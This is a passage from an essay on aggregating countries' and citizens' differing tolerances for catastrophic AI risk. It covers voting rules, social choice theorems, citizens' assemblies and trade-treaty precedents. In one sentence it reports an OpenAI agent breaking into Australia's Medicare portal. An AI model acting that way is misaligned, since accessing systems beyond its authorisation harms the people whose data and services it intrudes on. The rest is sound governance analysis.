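| One vote per person | Allowed, 3 billion to 2 billion | Allowed, 4 billion to 1 billion |
| Total expected gain | Allowed, +61 billion | Allowed, +60 billion |

Nobody's values have changed. A had refused because of its estimate of the danger and C because its benefit was small, but both refusals counted the same in the first vote. This is the main reason to combine beliefs and values separately. Countries can first try to agree on the danger, where evidence is relevant, and then decide what risk is worth taking.

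The pooled figure may not be what anyone believes, however. People in A may still put the risk at 10% and feel overruled. If their evidence is better than B's, averaging has diluted it. The choice of weights can also decide the outcome. With equal weight for each country, the estimate is 4.7%, and A narrowly accepts. If A's estimate received more than about 35% of the weight, A would refuse.

### Harsanyi's theorem

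The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up gains and losses. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to two papers. The 1953 paper contains the argument about choosing without knowing one's place in society. The 1955 paper adds what economists now call the *social aggregation theorem*, which doesn't need that thought experiment.

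Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both individuals and society maximise expected utility, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Suppose a clinic can treat 100 patients from two villages. It could treat 50 from each, or toss a coin and treat 100 from the winning village. If each village cares only about the expected number of its own people treated, both are indifferent between the two options, so the rule requires society to be indifferent too. A society that disliked lopsided results would break the rule, because it would think either result of the toss worse than the even split. Anyone who thinks such a society reasonable has a reason to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

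The theorem doesn't require equal weights, as the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out. Harsanyi derived equal weights from the idea that an impartial person should imagine an equal chance of being anyone. In the three-country example, at a risk of 3.6%, each person in C would have to count about 24 times as much as anyone else before the sum turned negative.

### Unanimity for opposite reasons

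Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people disagree about them in the example, and they disagree about them for AI. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) dropped this assumption in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They required a group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. If all members held the same belief, the group had to hold it too. The group also had to satisfy the *Pareto principle*, which means never rejecting an option in favour of one that everybody likes less. They proved that a procedure can meet all these conditions only if one member dictates the group's beliefs.

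When people's beliefs differ, a group that averages those beliefs and adds their utilities can reject an option they all prefer. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen who each value victory at 1, a fatal defeat at −5 and no duel at 0. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he expects to gain 0.85 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.1, and both prefer to fight. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so the group would forbid the duel.

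If two rival powers were each confident of building superintelligence first, both might prefer a race to a treaty, even though at least one of them would have to be overconfident.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some residents want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life, and others want it because they are sure it won't. He thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no grounds to pay for the bridge, because their reasons conflict.

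Gilboa and his co-authors therefore restrict the Pareto principle to *lotteries*, their term for options where everybody agrees on the probability of each outcome. Under the restricted principle, if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. They assume that each person, and society, maximises expected utility using subjective probabilities. They prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. Pooling the three countries' estimates and then adding up their gains and losses fits this form. The theorem does not determine the weights, and the weights on beliefs need not match the weights on values.

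Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a less demanding test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken, so unanimity should count only if some single belief could justify the choice for everyone. Suppose benefit sharing raised A's benefit from 5 units to 12 and C's from 1 to 2.1. All three countries would then accept the system, although A would still put the risk at 10% and the others at 2%. The 2004 condition would not make their agreement binding, because the system would not be a lottery. The agreement would pass the 2013 test, because all three would also accept the system if they shared the 2% estimate. The duel fails this test because no single belief gives both men a good enough chance of winning.

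### When the pooled estimate misleads

Agreement about probabilities can also mislead, because people may hold different pieces of the evidence. Mongin illustrates this with balls drawn from an urn, but it applies equally to safety tests. Suppose a system will cause a catastrophe if and only if it has two independent faults, each with a prior probability of 10%. One country's safety institute tests only for the first fault and finds it, while another country's institute tests only for the second and finds it. Neither knows the other's result, so each puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The average is also 10%, but anyone who saw both results would know that the catastrophe was certain.

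If both countries have a threshold of 20%, both accept the system. They also agree on the probability, so even the restricted Pareto principle supports going ahead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle could have pooled their evidence instead. That is a strong reason to share test results before averaging anything. But governments and companies may refuse to share them, and rivals may doubt what they receive.

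Simple averages also give different results depending on whether countries update on new evidence before or after averaging, though the order should not affect how dangerous a system appears. Suppose a test produces a warning sign that is four times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. If each country updates its own estimate and they then average the results by population, the combined risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 12.2%. If they average first and then update, it rises to 13.0%.

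Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid such inconsistencies by adding up values but combining beliefs geometrically. In the example, this means multiplying the odds of catastrophe after raising each country's odds to the power of its share of the population:

(1/9)^0.2 × (1/49)^0.8 ≈ 0.029.

These odds correspond to a risk of 2.8%, and the warning sign raises it to 10.3% whichever order the countries follow. The geometric method gives A's high estimate less influence, which some people will consider a fault when the harm is extinction.

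A group can also decline to settle on one estimate of the danger. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes earlier work in which society keeps a set of estimates, each a weighted combination of individual beliefs. Here the set could run from 2% to 10%. Total expected gain would favour the system across that range, since it turns negative only above 13.9%. The strictest threshold would block the system across the same range. Only the vote by country depends on which estimate is right, because A changes its vote at 4.8%. So it's worth checking whether a dispute about the danger affects the decision before spending years trying to resolve it.

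### Differences in caution

People can agree on how likely and how valuable each outcome is but still choose differently, because some care more about the worst case. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that a wide range of attitudes to risk is rational. She represents them with a *risk function*, which converts the probability of gaining at least a certain amount into the weight a person gives that gain.

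In her example, someone has a dull job worth 4 units and could join a start-up. The start-up offers a 20% chance of 1 unit, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, so it is very slightly better than the job. A cautious person might square the probabilities. The first unit is certain and counts in full. The next 3 units arrive with a probability of 0.8, so they get a weight of 0.64. The following 2 get 0.09, and the last gets 0.0001. The start-up is then worth

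1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.09 + 0.0001 ≈ 3.1,

and the cautious person stays put.

The same weighting lowers everyone's threshold for catastrophe. A person who squares probabilities accepts the AI system when

(1 − *p*)² ≥ *L*/(*b* + *L*).

The threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4% in Country A, from 20% to 10.6% in B and from 1.0% to 0.5% in C. At the pooled estimate of 3.6%, A would refuse again and the vote by country would reverse for a second time, even though A's people had not changed their estimate of the danger or how much they value the benefit. A survey that measured only those two things would therefore predict A's vote incorrectly.

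Buchak proposes two rules for making choices on behalf of other people. If we know how much risk someone is willing to take, we should choose as they would. If we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder. Heat would cure a spasm but badly aggravate a pulled muscle, while ice would be safe but only slightly helpful at best. If the two injuries are equally likely, we should apply ice, even if we would try heat on ourselves. We should still apply ice if we learn that most people would risk heat but a sizeable minority would refuse.

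This second rule would apply to most of the world, because hardly any studies outside Australia have measured tolerance for the risk of an AI catastrophe. But its effect depends on which attitudes are reasonable. Buchak thinks it is unreasonable to never leave home for fear of a car accident. If refusing any risk of extinction is reasonable, her rule nearly gives the most cautious people a veto. If it isn't, somebody has to decide how much caution is unreasonable.

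Caution doesn't always favour preventing extinction. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen discusses the claim that risk-averse people should care less about humanity's survival, because a long future could also go terribly wrong, and raises objections to it.

Buchak also applies her theory to the choice Harsanyi and Rawls imagined people making behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In her version, the people choosing give extra weight to worse positions without ignoring the others. Suppose they square probabilities and consider only gains and losses from the system. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five billion people would then accept a risk of up to 5.0%, compared with 13.9% for someone who maximised the expected result.

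Buchak limits her argument to distributions whose outcomes are certain, which excludes AI risk. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that extending the argument to uncertain prospects leads to choices that violate everyone's preferences and choices that guarantee worse distributions.

### Blessenohl's dilemma

According to *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), the philosopher Simon Blessenohl found that any planner who tries to respect different attitudes to risk must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse.

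Suppose an AI project has an even chance of earning 100 units or nothing. A cautious country that squares probabilities values this chance at 25 units, while a bold country that takes their square root values it at 71. Under Plan 1, the cautious country gets the uncertain earnings and the bold country gets a fixed 55 units. Under Plan 2, the bold country gets the uncertain earnings and the cautious country gets a fixed 45 units.

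| | Cautious country | Bold country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, project succeeds | 100 | 55 | 155 |
| Plan 1, project fails | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Plan 2, project succeeds | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Plan 2, project fails | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Both countries prefer Plan 2. The cautious country prefers a certain 45 units to a gamble it values at 25, and the bold country prefers the gamble to 55 units. But Plan 2 produces 10 units less in total whether the project succeeds or fails, so a planner who doesn't mind how the units are divided will regret it either way.

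The 2022 paper proposes a solution based on the complaints individuals could make. A planner using it might defend Plan 2 by saying that each country got the plan it wanted. The defence is less convincing if the missing 10 units would have paid for vaccines in a third country.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, considers two modest requirements: society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should follow any preference that everyone shares. For any given set of individual preferences over riskless outcomes, these requirements force society to adopt one person's attitude to risk rather than an average.

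### Weitzman's supermajority

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) designed a voting rule for a technology that one country could deploy with effects on every other. His example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only about $8 billion a year, so many countries could afford it alone, and others would find it hard to undo. Without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for the whole world. Weitzman calls that country a *free driver*, by contrast with a free rider, who enjoys what others pay for.

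Weitzman assumes that too much of the technology is worse than too little. Let *λ* be the harm to a person who gets one unit more than they want, and 1 − *λ* the harm to a person who gets one unit less. For a yes-or-no decision with a share *s* of people in favour, going ahead does harm of *λ*(1 − *s*) and refusing does harm of (1 − *λ*)*s*. Going ahead is better when

*s* > *λ*.

If excess is three times as bad as shortfall, *λ* is 3/4 and approval should require a three-quarters majority. In the three-country example, B's 60% would not be enough. With the pooled estimate, A would join B and the system would pass with 80%.

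Weitzman proved a similar result for choices about *how much* of a technology to use. Under his rule, a three-quarters majority can raise the level, and a quarter of the votes can lower it. Suppose C wants no advanced AI, A wants a level of 2 and B wants 8. Without a rule, the level would be 8. With the rule, A and B have enough votes to raise it from 0 to 2, but B alone can't raise it further. If the level started at 8, A and C could lower it to 2, but C's 20% of the votes would be too few to lower it further. In Weitzman's model, a level of 2 also minimizes total harm.

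The result depends on his assumption, which he admits is very strong, that everyone suffers equally from each unit of excess and equally from each unit of shortfall. In the three-country example, B's people could gain far more than C's could lose, so a system that the three-quarters rule blocks would produce a net expected gain. Harm from AI may also rise suddenly at some level instead of steadily. A quarter of voters can reduce the particles in the atmosphere, but with AI their power to lower the level is useful only before a catastrophe, because they can't bring back a civilisation.

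The three-to-one ratio is also arbitrary, as Weitzman says. When the harm from excess is large enough relative to shortfall, the supermajority requirement is almost a veto. If excess were 99 times as bad as shortfall, approval would need 99% of the vote, and a country with little more than 1% of the world's people could block the system.

### What each rule costs and whom it favours

If the three countries agree on the danger, each rule sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest maximum is twenty times the lowest.

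| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Country whose threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and B can build | 20% | B |
| One vote per person | 20% | B |
| Total expected gain | 13.9% | None alone |
| One vote per country | 4.8% | A |
| Three-quarters of people | 4.8% | A |
| Every country must accept | 1.0% | C |

Requiring every country's consent protects people who would gain little from AI. If the risk really is 2%, the rule deprives B's people of 22.5 units each. It also lets C demand far more than would compensate it for its risk, since B would rather give up most of its expected gain than lose the project. The rule becomes stricter as more countries join, because each new member could have a lower threshold than all the others.

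Giving each country one vote favours small countries and makes the result depend on where borders lie. If B split into three countries of a billion people each, the original vote would become three to two in favour, although nobody had changed their mind.

One vote per person favours large populations and ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose. If B's benefit were only 2.1 units instead of 25, its people would still vote yes, because at their estimate of 2% they would expect to gain about 0.06 units each. On their own estimates, A's people would expect to lose 5.5 units each and C's about 1, but B's majority would outvote them.

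Adding up expected gains avoids that result but favours whoever expects to gain most, even if they share nothing with the losers. If officials measured gains and losses in money, rich people's gains would count for more than they should. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If C claimed the risk was 54% instead of 2%, the pooled estimate would rise to 14% and the total would turn negative. Voting rules like Weitzman's are harder to manipulate, because a country that already opposes a project gains nothing by overstating its opposition.

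A supermajority requirement favours people who are content with the world as it is. It harms those who need the technology most, such as a patient in B who must wait for votes from A to get a cure.

Each country can work out which rule would give it the answer it wants, so the choice of rule could become as contentious as the decision itself. Weitzman suggests settling the size of the required majority early, before countries know whether they will be in the majority or the minority, but countries with leading AI companies already have a fairly good idea which side they will be on.

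## Who has a say and who speaks for a population

Every voting rule needs a list of voters, and the list in the three-country example included everyone. Real decisions about AI leave many people out. Australians had no vote on the safeguards around the OpenAI agent that broke into their Medicare portal. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, but most people live elsewhere. Whether outsiders should have a say depends on what entitles a person to have a say.

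### Being affected and being subject to a rule

The *all-affected principle* is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a Roman legal maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much, and Dahl admitted the joke might have some wisdom in it.

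The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting rules. The Medicare breach shows the difference. An Australian doesn't have to obey the American laws that govern OpenAI, so she has no say in them under the all-subjected principle. The all-affected principle gives her a say if weak laws expose her to harm. She would have a say under either principle in a treaty that also restricted Australian companies.

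In *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, ed., 2022), the political philosopher David Miller explains why subjection might matter more. A state that can force people to obey shapes their whole lives and could dominate them, and a vote gives them some protection. But an AI system that escaped control could take away far more of a person's freedom than any traffic law, without anyone giving her an order.

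### Goodin's worldwide electorate

The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks the all-affected principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody can choose the electorate by waiting to see whom the outcome affects. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, avoids this circularity by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Almost any government could decide something that affects people on the other side of the world, so the electorate would include nearly everyone on Earth. Including people with no stake does no harm, he argues, because their votes would be random and cancel out.

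National electorates used to be a reasonable approximation of the people affected by a decision. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that people once had their most frequent, deepest and most certain dealings with their neighbours, but that wars and farm subsidies now affect people far away. He thinks the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a state's laws, would also enlarge the electorate, since many states claim the right to prosecute people anywhere for terrorism or for counterfeiting their currency. Miller replies that a foreign law hardly shapes the life of someone who might hypothetically break it.

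### Unequal stakes, feasibility and self-government

One objection to a worldwide electorate is that people with little at stake could outvote people with a great deal at stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects them. It gives the example of three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly bothers the other two. If votes are equal, every proposal fails by two to one and everyone loses what they care about most, whereas all three pass if votes are weighted.

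In the three-country example, the effect of weighting votes by stake depends on how officials measure a stake. If they used the gap between a person's best and worst outcomes (105 units in Country A, 125 in B and 101 in C), B's share of the vote would rise only from 60% to 65%. If they used the expected gain or loss at the pooled risk of 3.6% (about 1.2 units in A, 20.5 in B and 2.6 in C), B would have 94% of the vote. The second method always gives the same answer as adding up everyone's expected gains and losses and, like that method, rewards people for exaggerating what they stand to lose.

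Feasibility is a more obvious problem. Goodin concedes that states may never give up their separate electorates, and that a world vote might even be undesirable while people care so little about strangers. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence, such as giving outsiders a right to speak at a hearing or requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. For example, an American regulator might have to publish an estimate of the danger to people abroad before approving a new system.

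Miller's objection concerns self-government. He thinks political equality requires a fairly stable group that decides many questions together, so that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. He also doubts that having a stake in a decision entitles a person to vote on it. Job applicants have a large stake in an appointment, but they don't sit on the selection committee and can demand only that it consider them fairly.

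### Whether catastrophe is the easiest case

A worldwide catastrophe avoids several of these difficulties. It would affect everyone, so there is no need to define a separate electorate. This holds even under versions of the all-affected principle that count only vital interests, because survival is one of them. People's stakes are also much more equal than usual, at least in what they could lose. Miller's comparison with job applicants is weaker here too, because a good selection committee has no personal interest in who gets the job, while an AI company profits from the risk it is judging. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise suggest that AI development should be under democratic control because AI affects everyone.

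Few decisions about AI concern only catastrophe, however. A large data centre in Ohio affects local jobs, water and electricity bills, and perhaps adds slightly to the risk for everyone on Earth. A world vote on it would give Ohio's residents almost no influence over their own water supply, while a local vote would leave the rest of the world unrepresented. Miller suggests that when the voters and the people affected don't match, it is sometimes better to change which questions a body may decide than to change its membership. A global body could set only the maximum risk of catastrophe and leave everything else to national or local governments.

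Goodin argues that a democracy may not wantonly neglect people's interests in life, liberty and property, because protecting those interests is part of the reason for counting votes. On that view, even an honest world vote would not entitle the majority to take whatever risks it liked with the lives of those who voted no.

### Governments as representatives

Governments usually negotiate treaties on behalf of their populations, but US policy seems less cautious than the American public, even though the United States is a democracy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a choice experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose regulations that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than ones that prioritised innovation, and this preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.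 Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worse than the European or Chinese one, even among Americans.

An American official could reply that voters elected the government to use its judgement, not to follow polls. That is a fair defence of most policies, and a preference for safety over innovation doesn't show how much risk Americans would accept. But someone who votes mainly on prices or immigration may be unable to use the same vote to express a view on AI. Americans who object can at least vote the government out, but a Kenyan exposed to the same risk has no vote in American elections.

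A government can also misjudge its public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than other people. If the officials who negotiate on AI mostly come from that group, they may assume that the public puts as little weight on safety as their colleagues do.

In China, policy seems closer to public opinion. Respondents there preferred government regulation to control by companies, and national rules to international ones. They also leaned towards safety, but so slightly that the result could be chance. This agreement does not show that the public authorised the policy, because Chinese citizens could not remove their leaders if they disagreed, and the state controls much of what they read about AI. But excluding China from a treaty for this reason would increase the danger to everyone without giving its people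 more say. Other countries can treat China's signature as a promise to restrain its developers without taking it as proof that its 1.4 billion people accept the remaining risk.

The third difficulty, disagreement within a country, arises almost everywhere, because only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI lies between countries. Suppose that 52% of people in Country B accept the advanced system, while 80% in A and in C refuse it. If each government has one vote per resident and casts them all for the majority view at home, the system is approved by three billion votes to two billion. But only 1.56 billion people in B and 0.4 billion in A and C accept it, or 39% of the total. Governments could avoid this by splitting their votes in proportion to opinion at home. Some campaigners would go further and add a directly elected chamber to the United Nations.

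### Children and people not yet born

Children would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and they have more years to lose. Democracies assume that parents vote with their children's interests in mind, and some theorists would give parents extra votes on their children's behalf. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more disinterested than parents. That may not hold for AI, because if Bostrom is right, older people have the most to gain from developing superintelligence quickly. A grandmother with cancer could reasonably want faster development than her healthy grandson.

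Personal guardians make less sense for people born centuries from now. If each person has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, someone alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years from now (Goodin gives 256, apparently by mistake). Goodin doubts that anyone could feel a parent's concern for so many strangers or know what they would want. He would protect them through public duties instead, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who could complain when the state violated those duties. A majority could vote to ignore the commissioner, but Goodin would call that undemocratic because the all-affected principle covers future people too.

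The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in the volume edited by Bowman, considers giving each future person a "guardian angel" who votes on their behalf. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. If future people outnumbered the living by ten to one, their guardians could win every vote.

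Guardians for future generations would probably favour caution about AI. A ten-year delay that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5% would do very little harm to someone born in 2200, and it would make it more likely that anyone was alive then. People who would die during those ten years might oppose the delay. It is also unclear whether extinction wrongs people who would never exist, so the guardians might be speaking for nobody. Children already exist, so they don't raise this problem, and counting them properly would by itself give more weight to the long term.

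### From first reactions to considered judgement

Most survey answers are first reactions, and many people have barely thought about AI catastrophe before a pollster asks. *Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, aims to find out what the public would think with more time and information. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue and question experts who disagree with each other. Participants then take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policy questions opposing sides can move closer together.

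A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to discuss AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose the issues they thought most important and drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for workers changing careers, and labels for human-made work. They also wanted limits on what AI can decide by itself.

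Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative group, because people can decline. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. 734 people completed the questionnaire, and only 177 of them, about 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected these imbalances by adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection.

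Representing the whole world is harder still. In early 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met online twice a week for seven weeks to discuss food and climate change (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). The organisers used random selection to get a mix of ages, genders and levels of education (*Climate and food from a global perspective*, 2026). This assembly shows that ordinary people from across the world can deliberate together. But if organisers drew 105 people purely at random, a country with 1% of the world's population would have a 35% chance (0.99^105) of having no member.

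No global citizens' assembly on AI appears to have met yet. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly, is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

### The Global Dialogues and other consultations

The Global Dialogues are the closest thing to a worldwide deliberation on AI. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Every two months, participants use an AI-based online interface to give their opinions and explain their reasons. This is cheap and quick, but it leaves out people without internet access, and participants don't spend days talking with people who disagree with them.

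More participants were hopeful about AI's effect on their communities than about its effect on work. About 53% expected AI to improve community well-being, and 23% expected it to make it worse. On work, 55% thought AI would make good jobs harder to find, and 28% thought it would make them easier to find. These figures don't measure how far deliberation changed participants' minds.

Other recent projects have also focused on everyday uses. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from that of news events. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should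 be used, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft, PayPal and several other companies helped organise the forum.

The clearest evidence that opinions change comes from an earlier forum for Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that opinions changed substantially and that people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together. Stanford CDDRL also reports that participants in a forum on chatbots viewed AI more positively afterwards. By contrast, the audience at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became more worried. The two audiences considered different questions and heard different speakers, so neither result shows what a well-informed public would think about catastrophe. Developers and their critics would need to agree on the briefing materials before either side had reason to trust a forum's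 outcome.

None of these consultations appears to have changed a decision about how much catastrophic risk to accept. Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation uses its results to test how well AI models predict the views of different groups. California invited every resident to an online consultation in 2026, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will help guide state policy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives the less encouraging example of Anthropic, which in 2023 trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans and found it less biased in some respects than its standard model. But a small internal team wrote the company's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, with advice from a few outside experts.

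Deliberation can change a decision when a government commits in advance to following the result. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The government had wanted to abandon them, but it resumed construction after most of the panel supported doing so. AI can't yet replace such a panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents chosen to resemble the Korean panel. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

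In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a worldwide process in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a set of principles within months. People from different countries would then debate the draft online, and national assemblies and a global one could later approve, amend or replace it. Landemore acknowledges that the companies would control the first stage and that their models can flatten differences between cultures. The result would have no legal force, but she hopes that ignoring it would damage governments' reputations, as ignoring the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does.

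In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose an assembly on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. They argue that it should be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think many rivals would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same, and that this trust requires a witness all sides find credible. An assembly might be more credible than evaluators invited by a company, but it would still need technical inspectors to tell it whether anyone was cheating.

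### Experts on probability and the public on tolerance

The need for inspectors suggests a division of labour in which specialists estimate the probability of catastrophe and the public decides what probability is acceptable. Engineers are better placed than citizens who have never trained an AI model to judge whether one could escape control, but this gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should face. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* extends the idea to emergencies. An assembly would set limits on official action in advance, officials would respond quickly within those limits, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted properly.

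This would give the public a role that experts now often fill. *From technology to democracy* warns that expert-led work on AI ethics can take questions about acceptable risk out of democratic debate.

But the two jobs overlap, because an expert who quietly chooses one way to summarize the risk estimates makes part of an assembly's decision. Suppose that the assembly accepts a risk of up to 4%, and that experts have three equally credible models, which put the risk at 1%, 3% and 11%. A panel that reported only the middle estimate, 3%, would clear the system, while a panel that reported only the average, 5%, would block it. The acceptance formula uses the average, but people who especially fear the worst case might want to base the decision on the 11%.

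Experts also make value judgements when they decide which harms count as a catastrophe, or how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. Requiring less evidence lets them catch more real dangers, but it also delays more harmless systems and the medicines those systems might have produced. The public, in turn, needs facts, because the risk worth taking depends on the size of the benefit. An assembly that believed a promise to cure most cancers might accept a risk that it would refuse if the likely result was cheaper software.

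Experts and the public would therefore have to work together more than once. An assembly could first say which harms and benefits matter most to it. Experts could then report the full range of estimates, along with their disagreements and any financial ties to AI companies. Finally, the assembly could set different limits for different cases, such as 1% for a system that would probably end most cancers and a far lower figure for one that would mainly raise profits.

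## How treaties on other hazards handle differing tolerances

A citizens' assembly in one country could set a 1% limit on catastrophic AI risk, but the limit would protect nobody if another government tolerated 5% and let its developers go ahead. Governments have had similar disagreements over hormones in beef, reactors near borders, nuclear weapons and plans to cool the planet. The resulting rules differ mainly in how much power they give the more cautious country, which has the most power when the danger comes in goods it can stop at the border.

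### Each country sets its own level

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can decide how safe its food must be. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* defines a country's *appropriate level of protection* as whatever level the country considers right for protecting people, animals and plants within its territory. Many members call this the "acceptable level of risk", which is close to what a survey researcher would call risk tolerance.

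A government that wants to block imports of a food must first assess the risk using scientific evidence. It then chooses a measure that achieves its level of protection without restricting trade more than necessary. Its measure may be stricter than international standards, but it may not tolerate a risk in one food and forbid a similar risk in another if the difference is arbitrary and discriminates against foreign producers. If the evidence is insufficient, it may restrict the food provisionally while it seeks more evidence.

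Under WTO rules, governments must justify their beliefs about a danger but not their tolerance for it. In a 1998 case about Australian restrictions on salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that a country may choose a level of zero risk, as long as it shows that there is a risk to avoid.

The European Community had tested this freedom by banning meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, complained to the WTO. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body ruled against the Europeans because they had not based the ban on a risk assessment. Their studies showed that the hormones could be dangerous in general but did not examine residues in meat. One scientist who advised the WTO panel estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, perhaps one of them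 from hormones in meat. The judges found that this single estimate, without specific research behind it, could not outweigh the contrary studies, but they did not rule that Europeans had to accept a one-in-a-million risk.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $116.8 million a year, or about 30 cents for each EU resident. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit more hormone-free American beef duty-free, and the United States began to withdraw its extra tariffs. In effect, the EU accepted tariffs and then granted more market access so that it could be more cautious than its evidence allowed under WTO rules.

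The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000) gives importing countries more control over living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. Under its central procedure, *advance informed agreement*, the exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and normally 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment. It may refuse even when the science is uncertain, and its silence does not count as consent. By that standard, many governments' failure to object to advanced AI does not count as agreement to it.

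The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export genetically modified crops, never became parties to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. In 2003 they complained to the WTO that the Europeans were holding up approvals of these crops. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the Europeans had caused undue delay, and it declined to apply the protocol because the complainants were not bound by it. A country that relied on the protocol to justify its caution could therefore still lose a trade dispute with an exporter that was not a party.

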